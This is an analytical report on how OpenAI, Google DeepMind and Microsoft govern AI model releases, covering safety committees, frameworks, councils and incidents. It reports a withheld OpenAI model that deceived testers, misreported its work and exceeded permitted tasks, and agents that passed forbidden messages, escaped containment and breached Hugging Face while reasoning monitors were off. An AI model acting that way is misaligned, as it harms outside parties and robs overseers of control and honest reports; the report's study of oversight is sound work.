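On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* report did not identify.

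This is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a planned launch for safety reasons. Jain explained the decision, but the reports do not name who made it. If management did, the committee had no need to use its power to stop the release. OpenAI has not said that the committee insisted on the decision, which would make this one of the most important uses of that power.

The faults Jain described are also not among the three dangerous abilities the framework tracks. A model can be dishonest about its work without being any better at making weapons or attacking computers. The memorandum lets the committee halt a release in this situation. The framework might still have blocked the launch, because it requires safeguards against unauthorised actions by a model with Astra's cybersecurity skills.

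OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the decision. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports what it has done, and they already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. The decision is good evidence that poor safety results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they would do so if the company had no recent model to sell and a competitor was about to launch one.

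### What staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Because no release was involved, the incident shows how information moved inside OpenAI without a launch review to collect it. Not For Private Gain gives the fullest account of who knew what. It was written by critics of OpenAI but relies heavily on the company's own disclosures.

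In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, which they should not have been able to do. The team did not understand the significance of this. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. Staff repaired it and resumed the evaluations on July 7.

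Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI realised only after that disclosure, about a week after the attack, that its own models were responsible, and it told the public on July 21. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

Incident responders appear to have made the most important decision, the one on June 27. OpenAI has not named them or said whether they consulted anyone more senior. Like the managers at Fernhill, the invented company, they could class a fault as minor in good faith and carry on. Other staff had seen another part of the problem in May, but nobody seems to have connected the two until July.

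It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee played any part in the decisions or knew of earlier failures to contain agents. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

Kolter's right to information might not have helped, because it covers only what the company gives its own directors. If managers do not tell those directors about a problem, they need not tell Kolter either. The Foundation could use its right to staff and resources to investigate, but nobody outside knows whether it has tried.

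Even a better-informed committee might not have stopped the evaluation. A report in late June would presumably have repeated the responders' advice that stopping was unnecessary, and part-time directors would have needed someone with the time and skill to question that advice. The committee's written authority covers model development, but ordering a halt to one test would have been an unusually detailed intervention for a board.

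OpenAI has since improved the first part of this chain, from the agents to the staff. When it replayed the records of the incident through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alarm at the point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Replaying a known incident is an easy test because the engineers knew what they were looking for.

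On September 20, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. The company has also built a control that can halt a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. This differs considerably from June, although the report does not name who ordered the 11-day stop.

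Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since said that a training pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they chose to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They cite this as a reason for common industry standards. It also suggests that there will be strong pressure against the next pause, whoever has the authority to order it.

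### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain's most practical criticism is that the committee consists of part-time directors, with no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but by September 2026 it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

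Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, so he may have been describing only where they work. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and would meet representatives of the safety and security teams. But those people work for the company the committee supervises, whereas internal auditors of the kind Schuett recommends would report to the directors.

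The second criticism is that the two boards have almost the same members. When Not For Private Gain published its critique, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also serve on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, appointed in July, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The Foundation's board can hardly act as an outside check on a company board with nearly the same members, though sharing directors does mean that it knows the business. The memorandum addresses the conflict with annual training to remind directors on both boards that their duty is to the mission.

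On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop training models on human feedback and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

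Christiano's appointment brought the committee a specialist who is willing to criticise the company and is better placed than most directors to notice when a reassuring report leaves something out. On the day he joined, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

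About six weeks before the deadline, it also met the requirement for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum, because only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now outside the company's board. The other nine could outvote them on any question that reached the full board, including who sits on the committee. Adding a second part-time expert also does not replace full-time staff.

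In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring the company to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. This would address a weakness that the Hugging Face incident exposed, because someone would have to justify continuing. The long-term goal, which OpenAI calls an aspiration, is a full safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI is still writing the rules.

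OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards from research through internal deployment to public release and confirms that the committee oversees the company's safety determinations. But it says only that staff "may" review those determinations with the Safety Advisory Group, a weaker role than in the framework, where the group makes recommendations on safeguards. If the review is optional, whoever decides which cases the group sees could keep one from it, just as the responders in June kept the evaluation running. Also in November, OpenAI brought in embedded assessors from four outside organisations.

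These changes address part of the critique. The committee has more expertise, and staff now detect and stop dangerous activity much faster. But there is still no public sign that the Foundation has its own people to check what the company tells it.

### The missing annual report and California's lawsuit

The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain asked the company to explain in the first report when the committee had delayed models and what the committee had known about the Hugging Face incident. The first anniversary of the restructuring was in late October 2026, and the company does not appear to have published a report by early December, though the memorandum sets no exact date.

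The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year totaled about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. These figures do not replace the report that the company itself owes, which should cover its mission.

In May, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). On November 16, Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack, which he called the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged conduct, according to the Associated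 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries. It describes the company's response to subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court has tested the allegations. The memorandum had promised the attorney general quarterly meetings with senior managers and timely information about the company's operations, but within a year he was using subpoenas to get that information.

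Bonta's claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, not for breach of the memorandum, so a court could decide the case without ruling on what the committee should have known or done. The case may still produce useful evidence, since Kolter's two requests for delay became public only because he testified in Musk's lawsuit.

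## Google DeepMind, a laboratory that became a division of Alphabet

A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a similar check on Google's control, until Google ended the talks in 2021. The laboratory, now called Google DeepMind, is a division of Google. Its head reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

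### The bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google paid £400 million for it, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which became widely known in 2019 through Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an investigation for the magazine *1843*. According to 9to5Google's summary, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created, "whenever it may be created".

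On paper, this went further than the powers of OpenAI's safety committee, since the ethics board would have controlled the technology itself. But the power began only once AGI existed. Legg said in September 2026 that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. On that view, the clause would not have covered any model Google has released so far, even if it had stayed in force. Outsiders also had no idea who sat on the board. Three years after the purchase, a *Guardian* article asked in its headline, *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

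When Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as the self-driving car unit Waymo later did. Alphabet's executives reportedly refused because AI was too important to the group's strategy and because DeepMind's only customer was Google. In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away.

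One of DeepMind's ideas was to adopt a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because it thought no single company should control such powerful technology. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). An ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, but most of the board's members were senior Google executives, who owed their jobs to the company they were reviewing.

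Google had already closed two bodies with outside members. In April 2019 it cancelled an external advisory council on AI after protests over some of its members. Later that month it disbanded a British panel that had reviewed DeepMind's work with the public health service since 2016, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

DeepMind had little bargaining power. Its founders had sold their shares, and it depended on Alphabet for money. British company filings show revenue of more than $7.8 billion over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Alphabet, while DeepMind spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's money on operations. OpenAI's directors had full legal control in 2023 and still could not hold out against the company's main backer and its staff. At DeepMind, the owner had legal control and also supplied all the money.

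### From research to products

In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis told an interviewer, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Five months later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" its progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis ran the combined division. He had far more influence over Google's AI than he'd had as head of a semi-independent laboratory, but he also became responsible for catching up with OpenAI.

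In October 2024 Google also moved the team behind its chatbot, the Gemini app, into the division. The move was part of a wider reshuffle that Pichai presented as a way to "simplify our structures", according to MediaPost's *Google Names New Search, Ads Lead, Raghavan Becomes Chief Technologist*. Since then, the same executive has overseen both the researchers who build Gemini and the product team that needs new versions of it. By August 2026 the app had more than 950 million monthly users.

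The person who hears about a fault is therefore also responsible for the launch, as at Fernhill when the safety team reports to the head of product. One clear advantage of the arrangement is that a researcher who finds a fault no longer has to persuade another division to act on it.

### The August 2026 reorganisation

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, leaving the division without a chief executive of its own. He reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

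A chair normally leads a board of directors, but Hassabis's title does not appear to carry that authority. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would be "advising across models and research", and Hassabis said he would advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders and work with Pichai on strategy. Neither mentioned a board or a right to approve or block a release. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) notes that DeepMind had not previously had a chairman separate from its executives. In the terms used for the other companies, Hassabis has an advisory role, while Kavukcuoglu makes decisions that Pichai can overrule.

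Hassabis may still be influential, because Pichai listens to him, he has a Nobel Prize, and many of the researchers Google wants to keep respect him. In September he, Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, became directors of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI. The institute gives them a public platform but no authority inside the company, and its essays "should not be read as Google's official view".

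Sources disagree about how much changed in practice. Peers argues in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running the division day to day. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer says that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Three engineers saw power shift from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. A Google spokesperson denied this and said that the division would keep its own leadership and its autonomy in research. The accounts from Peers and Nolan both suggest that the August announcement formalised a change that had already begun.

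The position of the safety teams is less clear. Legg leads the technical AGI safety teams, according to Observer, but Pichai did not mention them in his message or say to whom Legg would report. If they remain an ordinary part of the division, they report through Kavukcuoglu, whom Pichai told to "move fast and with clear purpose". Legg told the *Financial Times* in September that a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down the release of frontier models was "worth considering". But slowing Google's own releases would require Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to agree, or one of Google's internal councils to refuse approval.

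### Who approves a release

Google DeepMind reports having two councils of its own. The Responsibility and Safety Council, led by the division's chief operating officer and its head of responsibility, reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, deals with extreme risks from more powerful systems. Google also has a company-wide Trust and Compliance Council.

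Their role in releases comes from the division's *Frontier Safety Framework*. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google added no further safeguards. One level concerns substantial help with cyberattacks. Google also sets lower alert thresholds so that tests can give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

Under the February 2025 version, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which an "appropriate" governance body must review and approve. The framework gives the three councils as examples of such bodies. If a model reaches a critical level, Google may make it generally available only after such a body has judged the safety case adequate. A September 2025 revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

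Read literally, the framework lets the councils block some releases as well as advise on them, because a model should not go on general release if a council does not approve its safety case. But the rule applies only to models that reach a critical level, and the framework does not specify which council has to approve which model. The rule also does not protect the councils' leaders if they block a release against Pichai's wishes. They are employees, and Pichai can move them to other jobs or change the rules, whereas the members of OpenAI's safety committee at least do not work for its chief executive.

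#### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without the model card that normally describes a model's safety tests. The card followed about three weeks later. An expert on AI governance told Fortune that the card was "meager" and "worrisome". Google said that the first release had been experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.

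The card showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level. Google said it was preparing a response plan, as the framework required. People had been using the model for three weeks before Google published any of this. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about such tests. Google said it was keeping its public commitments.

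Google treated documentation as due at general availability, and the framework's approval rule applies at the same stage. A manager who calls a launch experimental can therefore release a model to the public while postponing some of the checks. The delay in publishing does not show that the tests were late or that a council failed to review them. Sam Altman's alleged claim that GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go before OpenAI's safety board raised a similar problem, because in both cases the outcome depended on someone's view of whether a rule applied yet.

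A delayed model does not necessarily show that a safety check is working. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed release targets in June and mid-July 2026. Engineers told Nolan that the company had given too little priority to the model's coding abilities, and they did not describe a safety objection.

### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon contract

DeepMind's founders reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling to Google. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google promised in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis, the head of the laboratory, publicly supported the change by announcing the new principles in a joint article with Manyika, which argued that democracies should lead the development of AI.

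Removing the pledge also weakened the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal council that judges projects against the AI principles. While the pledge was in force, a member who objected to a weapons project could cite a rule against it. Afterwards, the member had to argue that the project's harms outweighed its benefits, which management could reject much more easily.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had worked on the AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June over the deal. He had argued against it internally for months and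 had sought support from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

All of these people could object, and some had access to very senior managers, but none could stop the contract. In May a group of London staff tried to gain leverage by forming a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service.

Google's leaders may have considered the risks before signing the contract and decided that a democratic government should have access to the best models. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. With the independence it had hoped for, DeepMind could have made the same choice as Anthropic, with similar consequences, but as a division of Google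 it could not decide separately.

### Control over research papers

Google's managers have used their veto most visibly on research papers. In late 2020 they told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not tell her, she would arrange to leave at a later date. Google treated her message as an immediate resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said that the paper had overlooked relevant work and had been submitted for internal review only a day before the deadline. The paper appeared at a conference the following year.

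Gebru worked in Google's own research organisation, which was still separate from DeepMind. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the organisation had added a further review for papers on "sensitive topics" that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. After the 2023 merger, DeepMind also became more restrictive about publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and a review process in which researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former and current staff said the company had become reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make Gemini look bad. Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

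Companies have good reasons to review papers before publication. A paper can reveal trade secrets or explain how to attack a model or build a dangerous one, and it cannot be recalled once published. But the reported criteria mix these concerns with the company's reputation. If a manager can hold back a study because it shows Gemini to be less safe than a competitor's model, the review deprives customers, regulators and Alphabet's own shareholders of information they could use.

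Publication review is also some evidence that a large company can run a strict approval process without bringing work to a stop. Under the reported rules, a researcher needs explicit agreement before publishing a paper. Google could require the same for every model release, including those it calls experimental.

### The founders' votes

Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can choose every director as long as they agree. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Page and Brin own most of the Class B shares and together cast slightly more than half of all votes. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the result.

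Brin also came out of retirement to help with Google's AI, and one engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on". Anyone who wanted to delay a Gemini model for safety reasons might therefore have to disagree with a controlling shareholder who works on it. The same engineer could not remember seeing Hassabis in the part of the office where the Gemini team sits, though Google said he was present and regularly visited Mountain View.

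Other shareholders have tried to make the board's responsibility for AI explicit. In 2024 the investment firm Trillium asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee, which oversaw the company's major risks. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed.

The published percentages for such votes can understate support among other shareholders because they include the founders' shares. Suppose the founders hold 52% of the votes and oppose a proposal, and every shareholder votes. The proposal would receive only 48% even if everyone else supported it. A result of 20%, which looks like a heavy defeat, would mean that almost 42% of the votes outside the founders' control were in favour.

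In 2025, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit over its breaches of competition law. The committee could ask for reports on AI safety, but the lawsuit was not about AI.

Unlike the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic, Alphabet's directors also have no legal duty to weigh a public purpose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, describes the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic in several paragraphs of its index, but describes Google DeepMind's only as "For-profit company (part of Google)".

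### The case for integration

A single chain of command makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Before 2023 Google had two large AI research groups with different leaders. Now Kavukcuoglu runs the division and Pichai supervises him, so a regulator or director with a question about safety knows whom to ask. If a Gemini model causes harm, neither man can blame a semi-independent laboratory with its own ethics board.

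Google is also under less pressure to release models quickly. Micah Hill-Smith, who heads the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without it. Google makes its own chips, runs its own data centres and sells AI through products that billions of people already use, so a six-week delay would threaten it far less than it would a company that sells little besides its latest model. Google can also pay for safety research and computer security that a separate laboratory might struggle to fund.

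It is unclear whether Google would use this freedom. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the day of the August reorganisation, and Pichai told staff that they had to accelerate. Dean left Google that day to start a public benefit corporation. He said that working outside a public company let his team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Dean had a new venture to promote, but he also knew Google well after 27 years there.

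Established compliance is a weaker argument. Google has lawyers, auditors and review procedures that a young company would need years to build, and the 2025 settlement committed Alphabet to spending $500 million on compliance over ten years. This came after American courts had found that Google illegally monopolised online search and parts of the advertising market. Google's existing departments had not prevented this conduct, perhaps because it was central to how the company made money, and Gemini is becoming central in the same way.

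However, independence might not have made DeepMind more cautious. Around 2019, an OpenAI executive reportedly proposed that if either laboratory came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together so that neither cut corners on safety. Hassabis, who still had considerable autonomy, declined, preferring that DeepMind go ahead alone.

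## Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board and central responsible-AI office

Unlike Alphabet, Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, answers to a board of directors elected by many separate investors. Microsoft has reviewed sensitive uses of AI since 2019. In 2021, it and OpenAI set up a review process in which a joint Deployment Safety Board examined their most capable models before release. A year later, Microsoft tested one of those models on the public in India without waiting for the safety board's review.

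### From a product group to the board of directors

A launch starts in a product group, such as the ones that make the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistant. Staff answer a few factual questions about what they have built, and an internal system then determines which safety requirements apply. Product groups submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). That is about ten every working day, so the process relies heavily on staff describing their own work accurately. Microsoft has added quality checks to the process.

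The Office of Responsible AI, under Natasha Crampton, looks more closely at "sensitive uses", meaning systems that could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It handled more than 450 such cases in the same year, and nearly 30% of them involved systems built for a particular customer. The office also defines restricted uses, which come with limits on development or deployment, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It therefore has authority over whole categories of product, but when it reviews a single launch, Microsoft describes its job as giving guidance, which is an advisory role.

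Senior managers oversee the programme through a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council. Its other members are vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business.

The most capable models go through a further process under Microsoft's safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Staff test a model during its main training, after each stage of training, and before deployment. If the early tests show signs of a dangerous capability, staff rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may deploy the model only after safeguards have brought the rating down to medium or below.

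The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates", make the final decision. The framework does not name the officers, though Smith and Scott are the obvious candidates. It sets no limit on who may act as a delegate, so a fairly junior person could approve a model. Whoever decides must be satisfied that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they may count revenue as a benefit, since nothing in the framework forbids it.

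Microsoft's directors follow this work through the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which regularly hears from the managers in charge of responsible AI. Microsoft says the purpose is to give directors "visibility into progress". The full board could order a halt or dismiss Nadella, but the committee's published role is to stay informed.

| Body | Can it block a launch? | Whom it answers to |
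|---|---|---|
| Product group | Yes, its own product | Division heads, then Nadella |
| Office of Responsible AI | It restricts types of use, and advises on single launches | The Responsible AI Council |
| Deployment Safety Board | It was supposed to approve models first, but Microsoft went ahead without it in 2022 | Microsoft and OpenAI jointly |
| Executive Officers or delegates | Yes, for the most capable models | Nadella |
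| Chief executive | Yes | The board of directors |
| Board committee | No such power is publicly known | The full board |

Microsoft's account of its release process gives the number of reviews but not how many launches reviewers delayed, changed or refused. A few individual changes are on record. In one case, staff testing the image generator MAI-Image-1 found that it sometimes added children to scenes when nobody had asked for them. They made the safety filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

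*Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 to selected customers instead of launching it fully on Azure, its cloud service. Earlier that year, Nadella had moved quickly to add new models to Azure. Microsoft sells models from many companies, so restricting one of them hurts its business much less than holding back Copilot would.

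### The test in India

Sources disagree about whether the Deployment Safety Board belonged to OpenAI alone or to Microsoft and OpenAI jointly. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes it as OpenAI's, and *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) likewise calls the safety board in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute internal to OpenAI. But Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) calls it "our joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board". The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft's description is the better evidence because the company had no reason to invent an obligation for itself. Microsoft also told the British government that it had used the process on several frontier models.

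Microsoft had bypassed the joint board's review at least once. In 2022 it put an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing for users in India, who did not know they were using it. OpenAI had advised against the test, and the board had not approved it, according to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site summarising an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. The investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Microsoft at first denied the test and later confirmed it.

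OpenAI's directors found out by chance. Neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman mentioned India at a six-hour board meeting around that time, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show. After the meeting, somebody told Tasha McCauley, one of the independent directors, in a hallway.

It is less certain that Altman was hiding something. TBPN Digest presents his silence as a failure to report a breach, while Madhyamam Online says OpenAI's leaders did not learn of the test at the time. If OpenAI had advised against the test, someone there knew about the plan, though not necessarily Altman.

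The directors had a second reason to distrust what they heard about safety reviews. That same winter, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, lists both episodes among the events that turned the directors against Altman before they dismissed him in November 2023.

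The test does not seem to have slowed Microsoft down. In February 2023 the company launched a new Bing with a GPT-4 chatbot. OpenAI had warned that the model might give inaccurate or bizarre answers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Within weeks the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine.

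Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered this behaviour months earlier. According to Semafor, a Microsoft executive had claimed that the chatbot ran in several countries for a year without such complaints, then acknowledged that his team had missed some. Microsoft said its chat tests in India had begun in late 2020 with earlier models, so these complaints may not have involved GPT-4. But Microsoft ran the tests to gather feedback, and some of the most important feedback did not reach the people preparing the launch.

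Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, also told the jury in Musk's lawsuit about the India test. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

Microsoft could not have known how the review would turn out before anyone had done it, though it could reasonably reply that a limited trial is a good way to find faults and that GPT-4 did no great harm. Skipping one review because a model seems safe also makes it easier for the next manager in a hurry to do the same.

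The case also exposes a weakness in the joint board's design. Both companies had agreed to require the board's approval, but there was no known penalty for proceeding without it. Microsoft ran Bing, and OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers. If Microsoft ignored the board, OpenAI could complain or perhaps threaten the partnership, but it needed Microsoft's backing. It is not publicly known whether anyone at either company faced consequences.

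It is not known whether the joint board still meets, and Microsoft's current safety framework does not mention it. The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops, but it also covers another company's model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A repeat of the India test with a partner's unmodified model might therefore fall outside the framework, although Microsoft's ordinary product reviews would still apply.

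### The ethics team and the security officers

On March 6, 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft told the last seven members of its ethics and society team over Zoom that the team was closing. The team had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The Decoder reports that an earlier reorganisation had shrunk the team and moved its responsibilities to the product groups. When one member asked John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, to reconsider, he refused, citing "very, very high pressure" from Scott and Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

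Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, so the closure did not end its central review. But the product groups lost colleagues whose job was to question a design while it was still easy to change. The closure also showed that the team had little protection. Scott, one of the two executives named as pressing for speed, now helps lead the council that oversees responsible AI.

Four months later, Microsoft (2023) promised that experts independent of the product groups would attack every high-risk system before release to find its weaknesses. Its central AI Red Team carried out more than 100 such exercises in 2025. This testing restored some independent scrutiny, though testers usually join a product's development later than designers do.

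Microsoft treated computer security differently from responsible AI. In 2024 a US government review concluded that avoidable mistakes at the company had let hackers into American officials' email in 2023. Microsoft responded by placing security officers in its product groups and tying part of its senior executives' pay to security.

Both reorganisations made product groups responsible for a safeguard. In 2023 the groups took over the ethics team's duties while the company dispersed its specialists, and the executives above the groups wanted speed. In 2024 the groups gained specialists, and their executives stood to lose pay if security suffered. A government review had also publicly criticised Microsoft's security, whereas the ethics team could appeal only to its own managers. Microsoft is not publicly known to tie executive pay to AI safety in a similar way.

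There is little evidence on the effects of Microsoft's security reforms or its elimination of the ethics team. There is no public estimate of how many break-ins the reforms prevented, and one would be hard to produce because Microsoft changed its staffing, pay and technology at the same time. The ethics team's effect is even harder to judge because there is no baseline for comparison. The Bing chatbot misbehaved while the team still existed, though the team was already down to seven people.

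A later incident gives a mixed picture of Microsoft's security. Outside researchers, not Microsoft, found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. A newer logging system limited the damage. It had recorded the activity, so Microsoft was able to search more than 90 million records and found no evidence of harm to customers. Microsoft does not attribute this result to its pay rule or its security officers.

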